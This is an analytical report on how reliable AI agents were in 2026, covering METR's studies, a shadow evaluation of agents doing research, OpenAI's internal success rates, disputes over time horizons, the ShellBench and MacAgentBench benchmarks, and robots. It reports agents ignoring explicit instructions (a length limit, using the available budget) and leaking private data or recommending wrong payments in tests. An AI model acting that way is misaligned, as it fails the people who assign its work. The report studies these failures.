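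METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study in which maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed agents' solutions to problems from a popular coding benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. The agents couldn't revise their code in response to maintainers' comments, as human contributors normally would, so the study measured the quality of first drafts. Both studies also used models that were well behind the best of late 2026.

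The work in these cases mostly lacks routine things like documentation and formatting. These don't seem to require any major new ability, and an agent with better instructions might supply them. Still, a company that relied only on the test results would have badly underestimated how much work was left for its programmers.

### Open-ended research

In July 2026, a Princeton-led team tested agents on much less tidy work. It asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, to answer each question and write a paper. The original papers' authors reviewed the results. The team calls this a *shadow evaluation* because the agent shadows a real study. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online.

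The authors rejected both papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a newsletter article by members of the team, says the rejections were unambiguous and describes what the team learned from over a hundred hours of reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.

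Both agents also managed their resources badly. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, though they could see what remained and had instructions to use it. When they asked AI tools to review their drafts, the reviews identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They even broke simple rules, such as a strict limit on the paper's length.

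This looks like good evidence that an important capacity was immature, because the agents had no trouble writing and running code but were poor at deciding which results to trust, when to start again and whether the paper was good enough.

But two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some team members were known for doubting that AI will soon speed up its own development explosively, and AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that this could have influenced the research. The team also recruited collaborators with other views, some of whom disagreed about why the agents fell short. The agents may have lacked creativity, or they may have been creative enough but stuck to their early conclusions.

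A reader of the article also pointed out that the experiment tested a model together with its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a record of its work. Tracking a budget or calling for a review may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. If so, a better scaffold could fix some of these failures without any improvement in the model.

The team thinks companies can make rapid progress on narrow, checkable problems, such as making models cheaper to run, but that this will speed up research as a whole much less. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole process is only about twice as fast. The argument depends on how much of research is hard to check, and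 two rejected papers are too little evidence to determine that.

### METR's tests of judgment

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, scored by time. In another, the model had to assess the quality of an argument from a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

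Kinniment and colleagues' report for METR, published on 20 November, combined much longer tasks with more tests of this kind. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the quality of those evaluations.

Press accounts of that test are confusing. The Newsroom America article says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR calls the performance of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar is a minimum standard of quality and METR had no use for evaluations that barely met it. METR's own phrases are the safer guide, and they describe a weak performance that had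 improved a lot in a year.

That improvement counts against the view that progress is confined to checkable tasks. But it is hard to turn into a trend, because nobody can say how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### What agents did at OpenAI

Designed studies are small because expert reviewers are expensive. Companies' records of their own agents cover far more work, but not under experimental conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI published the most detailed record so far. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%.

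Success varied enormously with the kind of work, as these rates show:

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates for broader groups of work from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

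Researchers often call this unevenness *jaggedness*. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for models that perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. At OpenAI, agents did worst at code that serves models to users, which is fairly easy to test, and did well at communication, which is hard to score, so the pattern isn't a simple split between checkable work and everything else. This may be partly because an answer can be useful without being perfect, whereas code has to work with a large existing system. Whatever the reason, premise 2 is much more plausible for a job building such systems than for one watching training runs.

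People still exercised most of the judgment. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), staff credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. There were exceptions, including one researcher who said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the models at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

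OpenAI's success rates rely partly on an AI agent that classified past sessions as successes or failures, according to the company's September post. OpenAI also used estimates of how long each task would have taken a person, and it left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Those sessions probably include many of the messier tasks, so leaving them out may have made agents look more successful than they were. An AI judge may also accept work that only looks finished. OpenAI has warned, according to TechRadar, that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

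Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they keep the hardest problems for themselves, the success rate overstates what agents could do with the whole job. Their choices can also distort the trend in either direction. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement, or send them more of the work they already do well, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI's September data showed notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table.

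OpenAI has warned that the mix of delegated tasks may have changed, which could raise the overall success rate even if agents didn't improve. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 30% of their tasks, with coding making up the rest, their overall success rate rises from about 30% to 41%. Doubling a success rate would take a much larger shift, so changes in the mix probably don't explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%.

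### Naam's factors of 33 and 41

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark results greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He estimates that the time horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes for tasks inside OpenAI. He gets about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. He says estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

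Those factors imply test horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's agents and about six for Google's. Naam estimates these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, rather than measuring them. Among the models METR has tested, five extra ECI points have gone with roughly a doubling of the 80% horizon, so he uses a model's score to estimate what METR would find. The highest measured 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times as long as 16 minutes. The models come from different companies, and OpenAI's newer ones may well have a longer test horizon than Mythos, so Naam's larger factor isn't absurd, but about half of it, in this comparison, comes from extrapolation.

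A bigger difficulty is that METR and OpenAI may be measuring human time differently. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the task. Naam notes that specialists can often be much quicker, by as much as a factor of ten. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a task it counts as 16 minutes might count as 160 minutes on METR's scale. That would cut Naam's factor of 33 to about three, and 41 to about four. The true correction is probably smaller, because ten is the top of the range, but nobody has timed both groups on OpenAI's tasks.

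METR's figures for how long tasks take humans involve the most guesswork when the tasks are long. When METR (2026) expanded its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

Ambiguous and impossible requests can also shrink a horizon dramatically. A researcher may ask for something that can't be done, or a broken tool may stop the agent. Suppose a fraction q of tasks fail for such reasons whatever their length, and the agent succeeds at the others with probability f(t), where t is their length. Its overall success rate is then:

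p(t) = (1 − q) × f(t)

If 10% of tasks are impossible for an agent, it must succeed on about 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes and its 50% horizon at 137 minutes. On the curve those estimates imply, adding 10% impossible tasks would cut the 80% horizon to about 11 minutes, and adding 15% would cut it to under five. At 20%, no agent could have an 80% horizon, because even perfect performance on the remaining tasks would only just reach 80%. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, and would fall to about 88 minutes with 15% impossible tasks.

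Naam's figure of 16 minutes already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. But the calculation shows that if the true share of impossible tasks is a few percentage points higher than he assumed, agents' ability on the feasible tasks is considerably greater than he estimated.

A clearer test also may not be a better guide to real-world performance. Real requests are sometimes ambiguous, and a good employee asks for clarification. An agent that acts on the wrong interpretation without asking has failed at part of the job. An impossible request is different, since an expert would fail at it too.

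Agents very likely perform at different levels on METR's tests and at OpenAI, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A factor of 33 is reasonable if the extrapolation holds and METR and OpenAI measure human time in much the same way. The gap could be a factor of three if METR's human testers would have taken ten times as long as OpenAI's staff on the same tasks.

### Whether the gap is widening

Naam's claim that the gap is widening at 80% success is based on OpenAI's records from June to October, because Google has published data for only one period.

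OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. In March, agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. In October the rates were 46% and 35%. METR's logistic curve can be fitted to each month's two rates by treating each group as a single task length near its middle (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
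|---|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is between the seven months of METR's original trend and the four months the press reported in November. At this success rate, then, there is no clear gap between the trends.

The implied 80% horizon hardly moved, even though OpenAI's models were improving quickly on benchmarks. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the ECI from August 2025. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have grown almost fourfold in those seven months. The much smaller change supports his claim, and the October result happens to match his figure of 16 minutes.

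The two horizons grew at such different rates because the curve relating success to task length became flatter. Success rose proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so length affected the outcome less in October than in March. One explanation is that agents got better at staying on course through long tasks, while unclear requests, missing context and broken tools kept causing failures at every length. Better models might then raise the 50% horizon for some time without raising the 80% horizon much. Another explanation is that researchers began to delegate harder short tasks as they came to trust the agents more.

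The 80% figure is also very sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded at 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes, double its March value. The same change would have raised the 50% horizon only from 133 to 153 minutes. Naam's estimates draw on OpenAI's monthly data and are probably more robust than this two-point calculation, but they are affected by the same changes in what researchers delegate.

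The measured trend also depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the new mix of tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. Changing the tasks within one benchmark altered the trend by about a fifth, so some difference between a benchmark and a workplace is unsurprising.

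This evidence makes a trend gap at 80% success plausible but does not establish it. At 50% success, the data from OpenAI fit a level gap better. A company could settle the question by keeping a fixed sample of old requests, running each new model on them, and having the people who made the requests judge the results. Changes in what users delegate would not affect this test, so it would show whether agents still fail at the same short tasks or users have started asking for more.

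## How reliability limits unsupervised work

If nobody checks an agent's work, its mistakes go straight into the accounts or to a customer. An agent doing a long task unsupervised therefore needs a very high success rate at each step.

### How errors compound

Suppose an expense agent closes the month's accounts in 100 steps, and any mistake makes the result wrong. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To get the accounts right in 90% of months, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time, since 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.999.

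| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent's error rate per step falls to a tenth, it can take about ten times as many steps with the same overall success rate. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step looks small on a chart of test scores, but it turns an agent that usually fails at the monthly accounts into one that usually succeeds.

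Real mistakes are rarely independent, though. Suppose the agent gets every step right for half of the company's departments and 98% of steps right for the others. Its average is still 99% per step, but it now completes 57% of its 100-step jobs instead of 37%, because all its mistakes fall in half of the departments. Multiplying an average success rate by itself can therefore greatly underestimate how many jobs an agent completes.

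### What recovery changes

The simple calculation also treats every mistake as final. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e but repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any harm. Its chance of completing n steps is then:

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. Repairing half of the mistakes raises the success rate to 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as making a tenth as many mistakes.

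Outside checks can make agents much more reliable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. One example is TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent must plan a multi-day trip that meets many constraints at once. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it did far better on any single constraint. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%. When researchers combined such models with separate programs that checked the plans, the best setup reached about 65%.

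An agent working alone may also get worse at recovering as its record of past steps grows. In a 2025 study that Albayaydh and colleagues cite, web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks, but fewer than 10% when the same tasks were embedded in a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. The best agents now finish much longer tasks, so these rates are out of date, but the problem is a good reason not to assume that r stays constant over a long job.

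Some mistakes can't be repaired. An agent that notices it used the wrong exchange rate can recalculate the claim, but if it has already paid the money to a stranger, noticing the mistake may not help.

### A constant failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord applied the idea of compounding to METR's data. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a skilled human would need. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, as a radioactive sample does:

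p(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon, which works as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is below the 50% that a two-day horizon requires.

The model also gives a horizon for any success rate p:

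t = T × log₂(1/p)

On Ord's curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its original paper, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise. He found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two.

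The model fit people less well. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but theirs was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human data mixes people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate.

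### One agent, two curves

METR's logistic curve and an assumed constant failure rate lead to very different estimates of time horizons at high reliability. Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful example. In December 2025, METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes for 50% reliability and 27 minutes for 80%. For the newer Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound at 50%.

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on the logistic curve |
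|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The curves differ because they are based on different assumptions about how the success rate changes as tasks get shorter. With a constant failure rate, halving a short task nearly halves the chance of failure, so going from 80% to 99% success takes about four and a half halvings. On the logistic curve, each halving multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount, only about 1.5 for Opus 4.5, so the same improvement, from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 99 to 1, takes nearly eight halvings.

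Both figures in the last row are extrapolated, not measured. The logistic curve mainly reflects tasks that take minutes or hours, and extending it down to seconds greatly magnifies small errors. For example, Mythos has an 80% horizon of four hours. If its 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the curve would give a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. If its 50% horizon were 32 hours, the 99% horizon would fall to two minutes, because the better result on long tasks would flatten the curve and make the agent look worse on short ones.

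Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, withdrew his earlier hypothesis. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the constant-rate model:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it declines as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6, and his estimate for people was 0.37. With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds at 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% at a constant failure rate, but at 63% of tasks half as long as the horizon, compared with 71%. Anybody who needs near-perfect results would therefore have to limit the agent to shorter tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

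An agent's failure rate can fall as a task goes on even if the agent doesn't recover from mistakes. If some tasks are easy for an agent and others nearly impossible, the nearly impossible ones cause most of the early failures, and an agent still on course after an hour is probably working on an easy task. GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others of similar length, which fits this explanation.

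The logistic curve fits the available data only slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve can give a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

METR chose 50% as its main threshold because, as Ord explains, it is the easiest success rate to estimate robustly. A 99% rate is far harder to estimate. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at 99% of a certain kind of task, a tester would need it to pass about 300 independent tasks of that kind without a failure. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, ranging in length from seconds to many hours. Running each one six times helps only a little, because repeated attempts at the same task don't show how the agent would do on a different one.

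Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost perfect tasks and scoring. Impossible tasks already shorten the 80% horizon, and they would rule out a 99% horizon if they made up more than 1% of the suite.

Success rates on short tasks don't yet show which curve is right. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, METR's original paper found that the best models succeeded at nearly all tasks that take people less than about four minutes. For Opus 4.5 on a four-minute task, the logistic curve predicts a 92% success rate, while a constant failure rate predicts 99%. Both might be described as "nearly all", but an agent that settled 1,000 claims a month on its own would get about 76 wrong under the logistic curve and about 10 wrong under a constant failure rate.

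### The dispute over the 50% bar

When METR published its estimate for Mythos in May 2026, some commentators worried that the model had exceeded what the chart could measure. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success rate. The same tasks leave room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. He considers reliability the central problem of generative AI, and argues that a chart with a 50% threshold doesn't address it at all.

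METR's original paper contains a partial answer. METR found that the 80% horizon had doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. If the two keep growing at the same rate, the 80% horizon will reach any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was about four times as long, so the delay would be about two doublings, or about 14 months at the pace METR measured then. Marcus grants that the 80% chart has the same general shape but is much lower.

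Hamilton's analysis gives METR some further support. k hardly changed as models improved, so the curve kept its shape and moved towards longer tasks. If so, the 99% horizon would be growing as fast as the others, though nobody knows how long it is.

But METR's answer about growth doesn't address Marcus's main complaint, which is about the current level of reliability. An employer deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised this year needs to know its current failure rate, and parallel trends in the 50% and 80% horizons don't show that. The trends also may not be parallel outside METR's task suite. OpenAI's records weakly suggest that its agents' 80% horizon grew more slowly than their 50% horizon.

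The 50% bar is a sensible choice for comparing models, but it is very weak evidence about unsupervised work. Marcus is right that there is no good data at 95% or 99%, which is as much a problem for people who think agents are unreliable as for people who think they are nearly ready.

### Measuring reliability directly

A success rate doesn't measure how predictable an agent's failures are, which also matters to an employer. Two agents might each settle 80% of claims, but one always fails on foreign receipts and the other fails at random. The company can send foreign receipts to a clerk and leave the rest to the first agent, but it can't predict which claims the second will get wrong.

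In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these differences. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability, and settled on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the team did | How they computed the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Average of three scores, for matching outcomes, matching actions, and steady use of time and money |
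| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail | Success rate under each change divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1, then averaged |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | 1 minus the average squared difference between its confidence and the result |
| Safety | Had an AI model look for broken rules, such as wrong refunds | 1 minus the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity |

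The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide rare catastrophic failures by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

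The average hides large differences between the dimensions. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but their consistency improved little. They handled broken tools well, but some still did noticeably worse when the team merely reworded a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

Part of the lag comes from how the team defines consistency. If an agent succeeds at a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

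(2p − 1)²

An agent that fails all five attempts scores 1 for consistency, just like an agent that succeeds at all five. The team designed the score this way to separate consistency from accuracy. But when a new model solves a task three times out of five and its predecessor never did, the score falls from 1 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the new model. This may be one reason smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency.

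The results on predictability are harder to dismiss. On GAIA, newer models' confidence scores matched their overall success rates more closely, but were no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. An expense agent that settles 90% of claims correctly and reports 90% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a clerk find the 10% it got wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough to never make mistakes would be reliable, but current models are nowhere near that on realistic tasks. They acknowledge that two benchmarks with one scaffold each are a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry. Their evidence supports a more limited conclusion, that a higher test score is not enough to show that people can stop checking an agent's work.

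### ShellBench

In November 2026, a larger test, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or reconciling payments. The researchers based the tasks on more than 10 million requests people had made to personal AI assistants. Each task came with a realistic collection of emails, calendars, receipts and other files, some out of date. Half of these collections had 188 files or more.

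The team tested 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each combination. One model didn't run in one of the scaffolds, which left 53,100 runs in total. On most tasks, an AI judge checked each attempt against a list of criteria, and the attempt passed only if it met all of them.

| | Average of all model–scaffold pairs | GPT-6 Astra, the best model |
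|---|---|---|
| Passed a single attempt | 44.4% | 62.5% |
| Passed at least one attempt in three | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Passed all three attempts | 28.2% | 48.8% |

In a typical set of three attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra passed every time on about half of the tasks, never on a quarter, and inconsistently on the last quarter. If it had a 62.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would pass all three times on only about 24% of tasks and fail all three on about 5%, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. A user could safely hand over the half it passed every time, but only after finding out which tasks those are.

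The judge caused some of the inconsistency. When the team had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. But the judge can't be the only cause, because a similar pattern appears on MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers that a fixed program scores the same way every time. The best setup there solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries, but only 58.6% all four times, according to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026).

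ShellBench's strict grading also makes the agents look less useful than they were. One task asked for a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at, along with the files that supported the choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152 times, mostly because they didn't name all the files. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that 51% of failures across the benchmark involved missing information, which the agent had already found in 87% of those cases. Nearly all the restaurant answers would have suited a user who only needed a place to eat, but not an accounts department that needs a record of its evidence.

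Safety failures are a more serious obstacle to unsupervised work. The agent failed at least one safety criterion, such as keeping private information out of a reply, in 15.7% of runs overall and in 9.4% of runs with GPT-6 Astra. On one task about freight bills, 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Even among runs that met every correctness criterion, about one in ten failed a safety criterion.

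The 15.7% figure probably overestimates dangerous behavior. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion failed most often required a plan for collecting a child from school, and an agent failed it by not mentioning the child at all. That omission is serious for a parent, but quite different from sending money to the wrong person. Human reviewers also confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked, which suggests the judge was too harsh, though the sample is small. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to measure how much harm a failure would do.

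Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved the three leading models by only three to four percentage points, and the best pairing of a model with a scaffold passed 65.3% of attempts. Ready-made recipes for common chores, which come with the scaffold OpenClaw, made a bigger difference on MacAgentBench. According to Help Net Security, Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw solved 89.4% of the tasks that matched a recipe, while an agent working only from screenshots solved 55.9% of them. On tasks without a recipe, most models did worse with OpenClaw than without it.

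## Robots and driverless cars

The agents in these tests worked with files and web pages. LeCun and Sifakis make their strongest case that the technology is immature when they discuss robots and cars, which also have to deal with physical objects.

### Why handling objects is hard

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that engineers could fairly easily get a computer to play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but could hardly give one the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has been improving animals' senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people use these skills without noticing how complicated they are, while abstract reasoning is much newer and feels harder. His observation is now called *Moravec's paradox*, and it implies that how hard a job feels is a poor guide to how hard it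 is to automate.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and Lee, Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it is difficult because the robot must apply exactly the right force. That force varies by object, so a grip that suits a cardboard box would ruin a bag of crisps.

Human hands are full of touch sensors. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so there is little touch data to train robots on. Some recent results count against him. The designer of the Robot Olympics, a set of hard household challenges, had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to do both without it. He says in Scientific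 American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on cameras alone. Still, those robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average across the Olympic tasks, according to Rivière and Denain (2026) in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI. Robots may still need touch to do these tasks reliably.

Training data is scarce for other skills too, and Stanford HAI considers this the biggest constraint on robots. Language models learn from billions of pages that people have already written, but each robot example requires somebody to operate a robot or build a detailed simulation. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, gave entrants 1,950 hours of demonstrations by human operators, about a year of full-time work for one person. The demonstrations cover 100 tasks in seven simulated homes.

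Practice also takes more time and labor for robots than for software. A model learning to code can attempt the same problem thousands of times because restoring the files takes a moment. After a robot loads a dishwasher, somebody has to put the dirty dishes back in the sink before it can try again. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that this resetting makes testing robots laborious too. Developers can have robots practise in simulation, but skills learned there transfer to the real world less well for handling objects than for moving around.

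### What robots could do in early 2026

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain assessed robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They considered only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat a fixed program. They rated each task on a five-step scale similar to technology readiness levels. The table shows seven of the tasks.

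| Task | Rating | Reliability | Speed compared with a person | New places or objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human | Thousands of object types, in a space designed for the robot |
| Delivering food | Pilot deployment | High, though wheeled robots sometimes get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones in a handful of cities |
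| Sorting packages | Validated in lab | 95% claimed in an hour-long demonstration | 4 times slower | Not shown |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 5 times slower for towels | 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | Often low or unclear | 3 to 5 times slower | Not shown |
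| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot had done the whole job | About 40% slower at loading a dishwasher | Some wiping and tidying in unfamiliar homes |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | Not shown |

Half of the 14 tasks were in the lowest two categories. Apart from warehouse picking, every task rated as a pilot or production deployment was a form of navigation. Underwater vehicles were inspecting cables and pipes commercially, and thousands of driverless trucks were working in remote mines.

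Rivière and Denain attribute this to how much error a task tolerates. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Error tolerance is more useful than Moravec's observation for predicting which jobs robots will do first, because people find both actions easy but only reaching for the glass is hard for a robot. Warehouse picking is an exception because the company controls the surroundings. Amazon's Vulcan robot, for example, works where no people are allowed and calls for help with the few items it can't manage.

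A slow robot can still be useful. One that works at a quarter of a person's speed for 20 hours a day does five hours of human work. That is less than a normal shift, so the robot has to be cheap, but speed matters little for a chore like laundry, which can take all afternoon while people are out. Rivière and Denain estimate that many households would pay around $20,000 for a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. The humanoid robot Figure 03, which has folded towels in demonstrations, costs $130,000.

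The bigger problem is whether a robot can handle places and objects it didn't train on. A warehouse can keep its shelves the same for years, but a family buys new pans and rearranges the kitchen. Most demonstrations show a robot doing one practised task in one familiar place. Robots from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard, but that is weak evidence that the robots could fold a basket of mixed clothes.

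There are some signs, however, that robots can transfer skills to new settings. Physical Intelligence trained a model to tidy bedrooms using data from about 104 homes. In unfamiliar homes, it did nearly as well as a model trained in those same homes, although it often failed on the first try. This suggests that more varied data can reduce the problem. It is also evidence against the strongest version of the argument from immaturity, that present methods will never work outside familiar settings.

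Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own videos, which they often edit or speed up. Some of the reliability figures are inferences. Nobody has published a failure rate for the underwater vehicles, for instance, but Rivière and Denain reason that customers wouldn't have kept using them for years if they often failed.

### Comparing 89.4% with 12%

Stanford HAI compares two robot success rates, both from simulations. *EquAct* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.4% success at handling objects on a benchmark called RLBench. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which scored 12% on simulated household tasks. But Stanford HAI describes the 12% as success at "real household tasks", and attributes the difference to the gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable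 homes.

| | RLBench | BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated objects near a robot arm | Simulated houses |
| Robot | One arm | Two arms on a moving base |
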